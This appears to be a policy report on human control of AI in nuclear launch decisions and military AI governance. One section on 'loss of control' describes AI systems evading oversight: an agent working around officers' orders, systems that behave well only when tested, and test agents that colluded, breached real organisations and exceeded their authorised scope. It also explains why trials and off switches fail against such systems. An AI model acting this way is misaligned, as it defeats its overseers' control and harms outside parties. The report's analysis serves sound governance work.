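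AI advice is the hardest part of the launch process to classify. If a president sees only one option, a countdown and a machine's recommendation, he still makes the decision but may have very little control over it. A Chinese diplomat could fairly say that this was not human control, and an American diplomat could reply that the two governments never agreed on how much time or information a president must have.

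Orders given in advance raise a different problem. In the 1950s President Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him in some emergencies, such as losing contact with Washington. That arrangement would satisfy the sentence because a human commander would still decide. But suppose that on the first night of a war a leader tells a machine to launch if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital and loses contact with him. He could argue that he made the decision himself, hours earlier. The better reading is that he gave up control when he could no longer call off the launch, since governments are meant to "maintain" control. But that is a matter of interpretation, and a state afraid of losing its leaders might build exactly this kind of system.

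The American military evidently saw no conflict between the Biden-Xi statement and using AI elsewhere in the nuclear command chain. Within days of the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, outlined a vision of using AI to make the nuclear enterprise more efficient, according to a host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*.

A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu uses wider wording than the presidents did. It would require human oversight of all processes "informing and executing" a nuclear launch, according to the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group that favours military restraint. The society recommends the bill as a way to prepare for deeper talks with China, because the United States could pass it without waiting for Chinese agreement. The bill would cover most of the steps that the presidents left out, but its effect would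 depend on what counts as oversight.

### How much was it worth?

Sullivan defended the statement by arguing that rivals have to "start somewhere". He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he was worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on basically nothing in either field. On this view, the statement's main value is that the two countries agreed on something. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, adds that constructive norms on nuclear non-proliferation emerged between two powers first and then spread to others. A norm can also gain force later. If a Chinese or American general proposes an automated launch system in 2035, opponents inside his own government can cite what their president agreed to in 2024.

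Whether that happens depends on later governments, and the statement contains few instructions for them. Its supporters can still point out that China had avoided the subject in public for years and that Xi himself accepted the sentence.

The statement can be read as merely describing what both countries were already doing. The word "maintain" supports this reading, as do the American promise of 2022 and China's no-first-use policy. Six months earlier, when the Geneva talks began, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Neither government is known to have changed a launch procedure because of the statement.

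The year of negotiation is consistent with this, because Sullivan attributes the delay to distrust and to Russia, which have little to do with how China runs its missiles. The concession was probably more diplomatic than military. But a promise that is easy to keep today may become harder to keep if warning times shorten, and governments are more likely to accept a limit before their armed forces want what it forbids. Scharre noted that China's military had not yet made the pledge the United States had made, so the Chinese government's statement in Lima was new.

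A more serious criticism is that the promise doesn't cover the places where AI would do harm. Few governments want a machine to start a nuclear war, but all of them want faster warnings and better target lists. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov's superiors had full control over their decision, and the danger came from a false alarm in the warning system. Human control doesn't make a launch decision safer if the leader believes a false alarm. The statement could even do some damage if officials treat human control of the final decision as proof that the rest of the process is safe.

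Defenders of the sentence reasonably answer that the launch decision is the last point at which anyone can catch an earlier mistake. A president can doubt a warning, ask for another sensor reading or call Beijing, and a fully automated system would remove that chance. The sentence protects that chance, though it gives the president neither time nor grounds for doubt. A promise on warning software would have addressed that weakness, but it would have required both governments to discuss how their command systems work. China had spent the previous year declining to discuss even advance notice of missile launches.

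## Have other nuclear powers made the same promise, and what has followed?

The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022, more than two years before Lima, and India accepted the narrower principle in October 2026. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no clear equivalent promise. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to turn these separate statements into a common demand, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Trump administration has since talked to Beijing about human control of AI, but has not repeated the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons in its public accounts of those talks.

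### The three Western powers

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments wrote "we will maintain", whereas the presidents in Lima affirmed a need. Their promise also covers the steps that inform the decision, where a false warning would enter.

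The three governments made two other commitments in the same paper that matter almost as much. They said they continue to put procedures in place that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis, and that they were ready to help create secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear powers. A president with a hotline and twenty extra minutes is more likely to catch a false alarm than one who only has the final say. But the paper sets no minimum time, and it doesn't explain how a government could gain time when a missile arrives in thirty minutes.

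The working paper is not binding, and the treaty's other members never adopted it. The 2022 conference broke down when Russia rejected the final document. The next one ended in May 2026, also without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed language on human control of launch decisions either.

Each of the three has backed the promise at home in a different form: a law, a doctrine or a speech. A law lasts until a legislature changes it, while a government can usually rewrite its doctrine alone. A government can also go back on a speech, with only embarrassment to deter it.

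The United States has all three. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of doctrine, repeats the promise about informing and executing the president's decisions. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 puts the commitment into law without widening its scope. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but not software that gives the president a false warning of attack, because the principle concerns only the execution of his decision. The provision sets no penalty for ignoring it.

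In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. Under France's defence code, only the president may give the order to engage nuclear forces. The rule was not written with AI in mind, but a machine that gave the order would break it.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, also leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president. This is the closest Russia comes to the Lima sentence, but it addresses the separate question of which person decides. It does not cover what happens if the president is dead, the case for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter. One reason Moscow has avoided an explicit promise about automation may be that it would invite questions about that system.

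Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, delivered India's statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026. He said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), and added that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". This is a speech, and like Lima it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It probably requires India to give up as little as it did China, since India also has a no-first-use policy. Tewari said India was prepared to turn that policy into a multilateral legal arrangement.

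An older Indian proposal may do more to reduce the danger from false alarms. Since 1998 India has sponsored a yearly resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which calls for states to take their weapons off high alert. If crews need hours to prepare a missile, officers have hours to find out that a launch warning was triggered by sunlight.

Pakistan's position is less clear. It endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons. On 30 October 2025 it explained its votes on nine nuclear drafts but did not address the one on AI in nuclear command, according to the machine-made transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). In those explanations it objected to debates that sidestep the "legitimate security concerns" of states that rely on nuclear weapons to deter aggression. Pakistan has not adopted no-first-use, and a missile from India could arrive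 within minutes, so it has more reason than India to want fast warning, but that doesn't mean it wants an automatic launch. Its generals could accept the Lima sentence without changing their warning systems, as Washington and Beijing did.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel doesn't acknowledge its nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise who will control them.

A North Korean law of September 2022 requires something close to the opposite. If an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately". This may mean that officers have a standing order to fire, in which case people would still launch the weapons. It may also refer to an automatic launch system, or be meant to make enemies believe that one exists. In any case, the purpose is to convince Washington and Seoul that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation,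 and a promise of human control would weaken that threat.

| State | Public position on human control | Form | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Actions informing and executing a decision (2022); the decision (2024) | Statement of policy in law, doctrine, diplomatic statements | Against |
| Britain | Same 2022 promise; human political control | Published policy, diplomatic statement | Against |
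| France | Same 2022 promise; the president gives the order | Law, diplomatic statement | Against |
| China | The decision (2024) | Leaders' statement | Abstained |
| Russia | The president decides | Doctrine that does not address AI | Against |
| India | The decision (2026) | Speech | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No clear promise | None | Abstained |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having the weapons | None | Against |
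| North Korea | Automatic strike if its command is endangered | Law | Against |

### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025 and introduced it in October. The initial sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland were among those that joined later, according to the UN library record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined the six nuclear-armed states in voting no. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026),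 in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

In the adopted resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members of the UN General Assembly "demand" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. They urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They also call for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The resolution is not binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new mechanism and had no budget.

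The preamble describes the danger more precisely than the Lima statement or the 2022 paper. It links shorter response times, automation bias, hacking, malfunction and "hallucinations" (false model outputs presented as fact) to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

In the preamble, members took note of the Chinese and American affirmation in Lima, and of a promise by France and Britain in almost the same words as the 2022 paper. Oddly, they did not mention that the United States had made that promise too. The drafters may have been citing a later statement by France and Britain, or they may have doubted that the United States still stood by the wider wording. Either way, the Assembly recognised only the narrower American commitment, made in Lima.

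### Why governments that accept human control voted no

Before the committee vote, Russia objected that discussing AI in nuclear command separately from strategic stability as a whole was counterproductive, and said that nuclear-armed states should lead such discussions because the issues are so sensitive. It also called the resolution premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, and argued that any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations".

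The last point is correct, as the Lima sentence shows. But Russia wants to wait for agreed definitions, and in Geneva it has insisted that each state choose its own forms of control. If it holds to both positions, states may never agree on the definitions. Governments have often agreed on a principle first and argued about its meaning afterwards, as they did with the CCW's guiding principles.

The American vote fits a wider change of policy. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported that resolution's predecessor a year earlier. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegation was objecting to the companion resolution, but the same objection would apply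 equally to the nuclear one, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the two votes as part of the same outlook.

This doesn't explain Britain and France, which did not oppose or abstain on the companion resolution. Their difficulty must have been with the nuclear text, perhaps because it asked for more than they had promised. In 2022 they promised human control of "actions critical to" a nuclear decision, but the Assembly asked for human control and oversight of the entire command system, including software that reroutes messages around a damaged cable. A government that voted yes could argue that an engineer who monitors the network provides oversight of that software. Other states could then ask it to show the same for every program in the system, and answering might reveal how the system works.

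The demand also came from a group that includes some of the strongest supporters of banning nuclear weapons. Its text opens by stating that the total elimination of these weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. Governments that accept rules on how they run their arsenals may still not want the General Assembly to issue those rules.

Those are weaker reasons for opposing the request to publish a policy. The paragraph containing that request makes reporting to international forums voluntary and subject to national security, and Britain and France had already published the core of what it asks for. They could have voted against only the demand and accepted the rest, or abstained as China did.

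Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted for the resolution. It wanted more attention to how AI could reduce nuclear risk, but it saw the resolution as a "demand signal" for human control and for openness about doctrine. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, still limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India's statement ten months later is some evidence that the pressure works, though nothing shows that the resolution caused it.

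The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. India spoke in the debate that October, but it is unclear whether the committee then voted on a new text.

### Washington and Beijing since January 2025

The first formal step under President Trump came with Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the summit, and that the leaders ended two days of talks without a formal AI agreement. The White House then published a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the main points the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The Americans called the subject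 "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI".

Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or military use. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a little more detail on 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

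The announcements don't define an incident. The term could cover an AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese network, or a navy's boat that fires at a flare. Warnings about military incidents would be far more useful for preventing a war but far less likely, because a government that reported a false alarm from its missile-warning software would have to admit a weakness in the system that protects it. A channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a direct line for years.

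Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his statement alongside one from the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

| Date | Who gave the account | Subject | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Both governments, in writing | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "human control" |
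| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | Risks and benefits of AI | Not mentioned |
| 11 November 2026 | Bessent, in a speech | AI in general | "human judgment firmly in command" |
| 19 November 2026 | Bessent, on television | "any military decisions that SI makes" | "involved"; no autonomy for "major military actions" |
| 19 November 2026 | Xinhua | AI in general | AI "remains under human control" |

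A nuclear launch is a major military action, so Bessent's version implies the Lima sentence and extends it to conventional war. If Beijing confirmed it, it would be a larger agreement than Biden's. But the Chinese account says only that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, and doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

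The Trump administration has therefore neither withdrawn the 2024 sentence nor restated it in any of these accounts. Its officials could say that the new language includes it, but a later government could argue just as fairly that nobody put that in writing.

On the same day, Trump and Xi held their first three-way summit with Putin, the format Russia had said was right for such questions. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, the Associated Press reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A dialogue on nuclear risks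 could easily take up AI in warning systems, and it would include Russia, the one major nuclear power that has made no promise about it.

The US–China exchange on AI was due by the end of November, but it is unclear whether officials held it on time. Neither government had publicly put nuclear command on its agenda, and Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release suggests a focus on commercial AI. Expertise in testing models could also help with warning software, but only if the people who run the missiles take part.

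## Does "loss of control" mean a malfunction or a system with its own aims?

In the military forums, "loss of control" usually means that a machine has failed or that people have let it decide too much. Delegates rarely use it to mean misaligned agency, where a capable system pursues aims its operators did not intend. The clauses they have drafted on testing, training and switching systems off suit a faulty tool, but several would fail against a system with its own aims. The possibility of such a system became harder to dismiss in summer 2026, when AI agents under test broke into real organisations without authorisation, though none controlled a weapon.

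### Two causes of the same accident

Suppose a navy uses AI software to plan patrols for its uncrewed boats. The navy wants to deter intruders, but deterrence is hard to measure, so the developers trained the software to maximise the number of foreign vessels that turn back. One night the software sends boats across a boundary it was ordered to respect.

Perhaps a corrupted chart put the boundary in the wrong place. The software has then malfunctioned, and it will work again once a technician replaces the chart. But perhaps the chart was correct, and the software had learned that crossing the boundary turns more ships back. When an officer forbids the crossing, the software's next plan complies with the wording of his order but sends the boats across by another route. This is a mild form of misaligned agency. It requires only a goal slightly different from the intended one and enough planning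 skill to work around corrections, without any consciousness or hostility.

An accident caused by a corrupted chart looks the same from the other side of the boundary as one caused by a system pursuing its own aims. The difference matters for preventing another accident, because a corrupted chart stays corrupted when a technician inspects it, but a system with its own aims may behave well while people are checking it.

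This undermines ordinary testing. The earlier rule, that a navy needs about 3/q error-free trials to show an error rate below q, assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as at sea. If it recognises a share r of the trials as trials, and behaves properly in those, the number needed becomes:

n ≈ 3 / (q × (1 − r))

Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 if the system recognises nine tests in ten. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. The navy would not know what share of the tests the system recognises, so it could not tell which case applied.

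Backup switches have a similar weakness. If a boat has two separate ways to shut down, each fails once in 100 attempts, and the faults are unrelated, both should fail together only once in 10,000. But if both commands pass through software that the system can influence, whatever defeats one may defeat the other, and the backup adds very little.

| Safeguard | What malfunction requires | What misaligned agency also requires |
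|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic trials, repeated after major updates | Trials the system cannot distinguish from real use, and evidence about its aims |
| Training | Operators who know how the system fails | Operators who know that its account of its own actions may be false |
| Off switch | A stop that works in time, with a backup | A stop the system cannot influence |
| Records | Enough detail to trace a fault | Storage the system cannot alter |
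| Containment | Limits on area, time and targets | Limits on the networks, tools and other AI systems it can reach |

Evidence about a system's aims is the hardest to get. Developers can read the reasoning some models write before they act, and can study a model's internal computations. Neither method is reliable enough for an inspector to certify a model's aims.

### What the clauses assume

The remedies for unintended engagements in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS help when an operator misunderstands a tool. Under the testing clause, states should understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations", meaning what it can do, and should run realistic simulations. A system that can distinguish a simulation from real operations could pass every simulation and still behave differently when deployed.

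The deactivation clause is weaker still, because a self-destruct mechanism satisfies it. That is sensible for a drone that has lost its radio link, but if the drone's own software runs the mechanism, the clause relies on the system that has gone wrong to stop itself.

The clause against a system changing its own mission parameters comes closest to addressing misaligned agency, because it covers changes that the system itself makes. But it would not cover the patrol software, which never changed its parameters. The software had learned the wrong goal in training, before any officer set them. Diplomats cut the clause from the final report in September 2026.

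NATO and the states behind the Political Declaration use wider language. Their commitments to detect unintended consequences and respond to unintended behaviour could cover a system with its own aims. The word "detect" makes this reading harder to support, because the drafters seem to have had in mind behaviour that a competent operator would notice. The 2026 REAIM text does not define "loss of control", so the phrase could mean either a malfunction or a system with its own aims.

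The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) is the fullest official list of these worries. In it, Secretary-General António Guterres summarised the views of 31 governments and the European Union. He lists "unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters" among the technical risks, along with design flaws, cyberattacks and poor training data. The corresponding remedy is "clear operational boundaries and constraints". Governments also asked for ways to disable systems securely, but for when those systems are retired from service.

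Elsewhere, the report uses "loss of human control" in the same line as "increasing autonomy". There the phrase seems to mean delegation, where people hand a decision to a machine that then works as designed. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* uses it in much the same way, warning that AI in nuclear command could lead people to lose "effective human control" over decisions. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, made a related point at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, saying that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV.

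A ban on delegating the decision to fire also gives some protection against a system with misaligned aims, because a person must approve the shot. But that person depends on the system for information. If the patrol software has the aim of getting the boats across the line and also writes the officer's briefing, the officer's approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

### Who has raised misaligned AI

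Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and deep learning pioneer, gave the clearest warning as an invited speaker at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, he told members that "scientists still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". Speaking about AI in general, he named two threats, misuse by bad actors and "the misalignment of AI systems with societal norms and laws", and called for far more research on trustworthy AI. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* records that Guterres returned to delegation in the same debate, saying that humans must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions.

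Thomas Greminger (2026), the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, came closer to linking misalignment with war. At the launch of a report in July, he distinguished deliberate misuse of AI from unintended consequences caused by "a loss of control or misalignment", and in the same passage warned of military escalation and even unintentional nuclear war. But he placed the most acute risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, Digital Watch's record of a workshop, notes that participants worried about "AI misalignment in military contexts" where commanders rely on AI under pressure. A misaligned adviser and commanders prone to automation bias are more dangerous together than either would be alone.

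Governments know about the problem. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A Chinese standards committee's safety framework of September 2024 went further, describing AI that might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Some states cited the Bletchley Declaration to Guterres as an initiative relevant to military AI, but his summary of the military risks doesn't mention alignment.

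One reason is that the UN discusses civilian and military AI in separate tracks. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which belongs to the civilian track, reported in Geneva in 2026 on models that seem intent on deceiving the people who try to control them. The panel was particularly concerned about agents, and complained that without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

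Military forums barely discuss systems with their own aims. When the committee preparing the CCW Review Conference opened its general debate in September 2026, China, Sri Lanka, France, Russia, the United States and New Zealand spoke first, and according to the United Nations transcript, none of them raised the subject. Sri Lanka came closest when it said that machines must never be given authority over life-and-death decisions, but this is again a point about delegation. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants in the June exchanges feared faster decisions and more "AI errors and malfunctions". His account of the three days includes warnings about nuclear command but nothing about systems with their own aims.

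The Associated Press, in a report on the Review Conference that November carried by the Los Angeles Times, called the outcome another failure to set guardrails at a time when some experts warn of AI "going rogue". The reporter made that connection. In its remarks, the ICRC went no further than using the word "unpredictable" to contrast autonomous weapons with a bullet.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded with others, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and also promotes a study arguing that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". At the conference, though, Tegmark spoke about weapons that enable atrocities. His colleague Anna Hehir talked about criminals and armed groups acquiring them, as quoted in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). They may have thought delegates would be more receptive to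 harms they could already see.

### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Developers test how well agents can attack computer systems to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. In 2026, some of those tests reached real victims.

The largest case involved OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings, also in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had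 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed smaller cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three models had broken into real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

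The agents got out because of misconfiguration, since an agent in a properly sealed test cannot reach anyone outside it. In Anthropic's cases, misconfiguration may explain most of what happened. A model that attacks a real company because someone connected the exercise to the wrong network may be following its instructions against the wrong target, like the patrol boat in the strait that returns fire at a flare.

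Malfunction explains less of the OpenAI case, because a leak in the isolation doesn't account for hundreds of agents cooperating on something their operators had not asked for. That cooperation is misaligned agency by the definition used here. But the aim that METR identified was narrow. Training rewards models for scoring well, and these agents pursued the score too far, which is still a long way from seeking power or trying to survive.

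The delay in tracing the attack may matter more to armed forces than the motive. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If a navy's software had attacked another country's network, the navy's government would have spent those four days denying responsibility in good faith.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps separate the explanations, because everything in it was simulated and nothing leaked. The institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an authorised scope and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of runs the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside that scope, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor that,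 in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An authorised scope is the civilian equivalent of the mission parameters in the CCW draft.

These cases are weak evidence about weapons, because most come from exercises in which developers asked models to attack something, and the companies chose what to disclose. But they show that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions to reach a goal, and that the more capable of the two models in the British test did so more often.

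### How armed forces use agents

Most of the AI in current wars could not be misaligned in this sense, because it doesn't plan. Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, Mother Jones reports, and the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Such programs make mistakes, but they only recognise patterns or follow a target.

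The Pentagon has used Anthropic's language model Claude in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones, and its Maven Smart System helped to identify targets there, according to Klare. Neither account describes software that acted by itself over many steps, but the Pentagon is moving toward such software. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for military work. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project on agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Governments publish much more about such plans than about what agents do in operations.

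The companies that supply these models also reported the summer's incidents, although military versions may differ from the versions tested. A year earlier, Guterres had called the movement of civilian AI into military use "a growing cause for concern" because AI made for one purpose is so easy to use for another.

If AI systems with misaligned aims enter armed forces soon, they will probably appear in staff work or cyber operations before they appear in missiles. An AI intelligence agent, for example, might learn to overstate threats if its developers reward it whenever officers act on its reports. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 seems to have been an ordinary chatbot error, but an agent with that incentive could regularly produce similar reports in a format that officers trust. The CCW group's text would not cover such an agent.

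### Should these forums take it up?

Misalignment can reasonably be left out of rules for simple weapons, but the case for leaving it out is much weaker where AI agents coordinate many weapons or advise a headquarters. A munition that searches a valley for tanks has an image classifier and a flight controller, and it makes little sense to describe it as having its own aims. A diplomat who spends a session on rogue machines may also confirm the suspicion that the subject belongs to science fiction.

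One legal argument is that existing duties already cover loss of control, because states and commanders remain responsible whatever the cause, and a commander who cannot control a weapon's effects should not use it. These duties settle who is to blame afterwards, but they don't help a ministry find out beforehand that a system which passed every trial will behave differently at sea. A ministry that trusts its trials will sincerely believe it has complied.

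Campaigners have the most pressing objection to a debate on machine goals, because people are dying now. In the first half of 2026, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) told the June exchanges that faster escalation, bias and opaque decisions are already shaping military doctrine. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* asked states to concentrate on decision-support software and warned that armies will use AI in settings it is not suited to. When the CCW expert group opened its last session in August 2026, the chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours and no time for "lengthy and conceptual discussions", according to the United Nations transcript. A debate on machine goals would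 be lengthy and conceptual, and governments that want no treaty would gladly prolong it.

However, the safeguards fail in the case where people would need them most. Suppose an agent coordinates twenty boats, and a minister, after a call from the other government, sends an order through the agent to bring them home. The agent obeyed in every trial, so the navy has met any duty to ensure timely deactivation. This time the agent keeps six boats in place because withdrawing them would let intruders through.

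The minister's next call is also harder if the agent learned the wrong goal than if it had a bad chart. He can say his engineers have replaced a bad chart, and the other side may believe him. But if the agent learned the wrong goal, every copy has that goal, and the honest remedy is to withdraw the whole fleet in the middle of a crisis. His admirals would resist that, and the rival government would have little reason to accept anything less.

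Part of the dispute is easier to settle than it looks, because a well-designed way to stop a weapon works against both a malfunction and a system with its own aims. Negotiators in 2027 could ask that people be able to deactivate a weapon by means that its own software cannot block. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says that the ICRC proposed an effective means of deactivation at the November conference, and "effective" could have that meaning if the drafters explained it. Militaries are likely to object that an enemy may try to trigger a stop that works from outside the system. A navy might prefer a small risk of losing control of its boats to the risk that its opponent switches them off.

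Evidence about an AI system's aims is a poor subject for a treaty at present. The words "predictable" and "reliable" were dropped in the September talks, and "aligned" would be even harder to agree on because no laboratory can yet measure it. Governments could still compare how they test agents without agreeing on a standard. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has proposed a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels. Sri Lanka suggested that the CCW hold annual reviews until 2031 and set up a way to monitor new military uses of AI, which would give delegates a reason to examine agents before they are connected to weapons.

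The General Assembly is probably a better place to start, because its process covers decision-support software, where agents are arriving first, and it can act by majority. At the June exchanges, South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to consider what follow-up the Assembly should discuss that autumn. A session on agents, with the evaluators who investigated the July attack as witnesses, would fit that request. However, the United States, whose companies built the agents, did not attend in June.

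## How has United States engagement changed since January 2025?

The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it still does. Its attitude to voluntary agreements has changed. Earlier administrations wrote or endorsed several on military AI, partly as an alternative to a treaty. The current administration has apparently let the Political Declaration lapse, declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text and voted against the General Assembly's resolutions. It still takes part in the CCW, where it can block any decision, and it still talks to China. The Pentagon is revising its directive on autonomous weapons while it prepares to field far more of them.

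| Subject | Before January 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed | Opposed |
| Voluntary text in the CCW | Proposed a code of conduct (2021) | Proposed a non-binding instrument (2026) |
| Political Declaration | Wrote and promoted it | Process stopped |
| REAIM | Endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts | Did not endorse the 2026 text |
| General Assembly on military AI | Voted for (2024) | Voted against (2025) |
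| General Assembly on autonomous weapons | Did not vote against (2024) | Voted against (2025 and 2026) |

### The voluntary texts

In 2024 the Political Declaration was still central to American diplomacy on military AI. In a submission to the UN that year, the United States described it as a foundation for "inclusive, international dialogue" and promoted its ten measures. According to Just Security, the process stopped when the administration changed. It is unclear whether the State Department still lists the endorsing states or whether any of them has asked to leave. Leaving would make little practical difference, since the Declaration does not require states to attend meetings or file reports. The other states that chaired its working groups could have continued without the United States, but it is unclear whether they tried.

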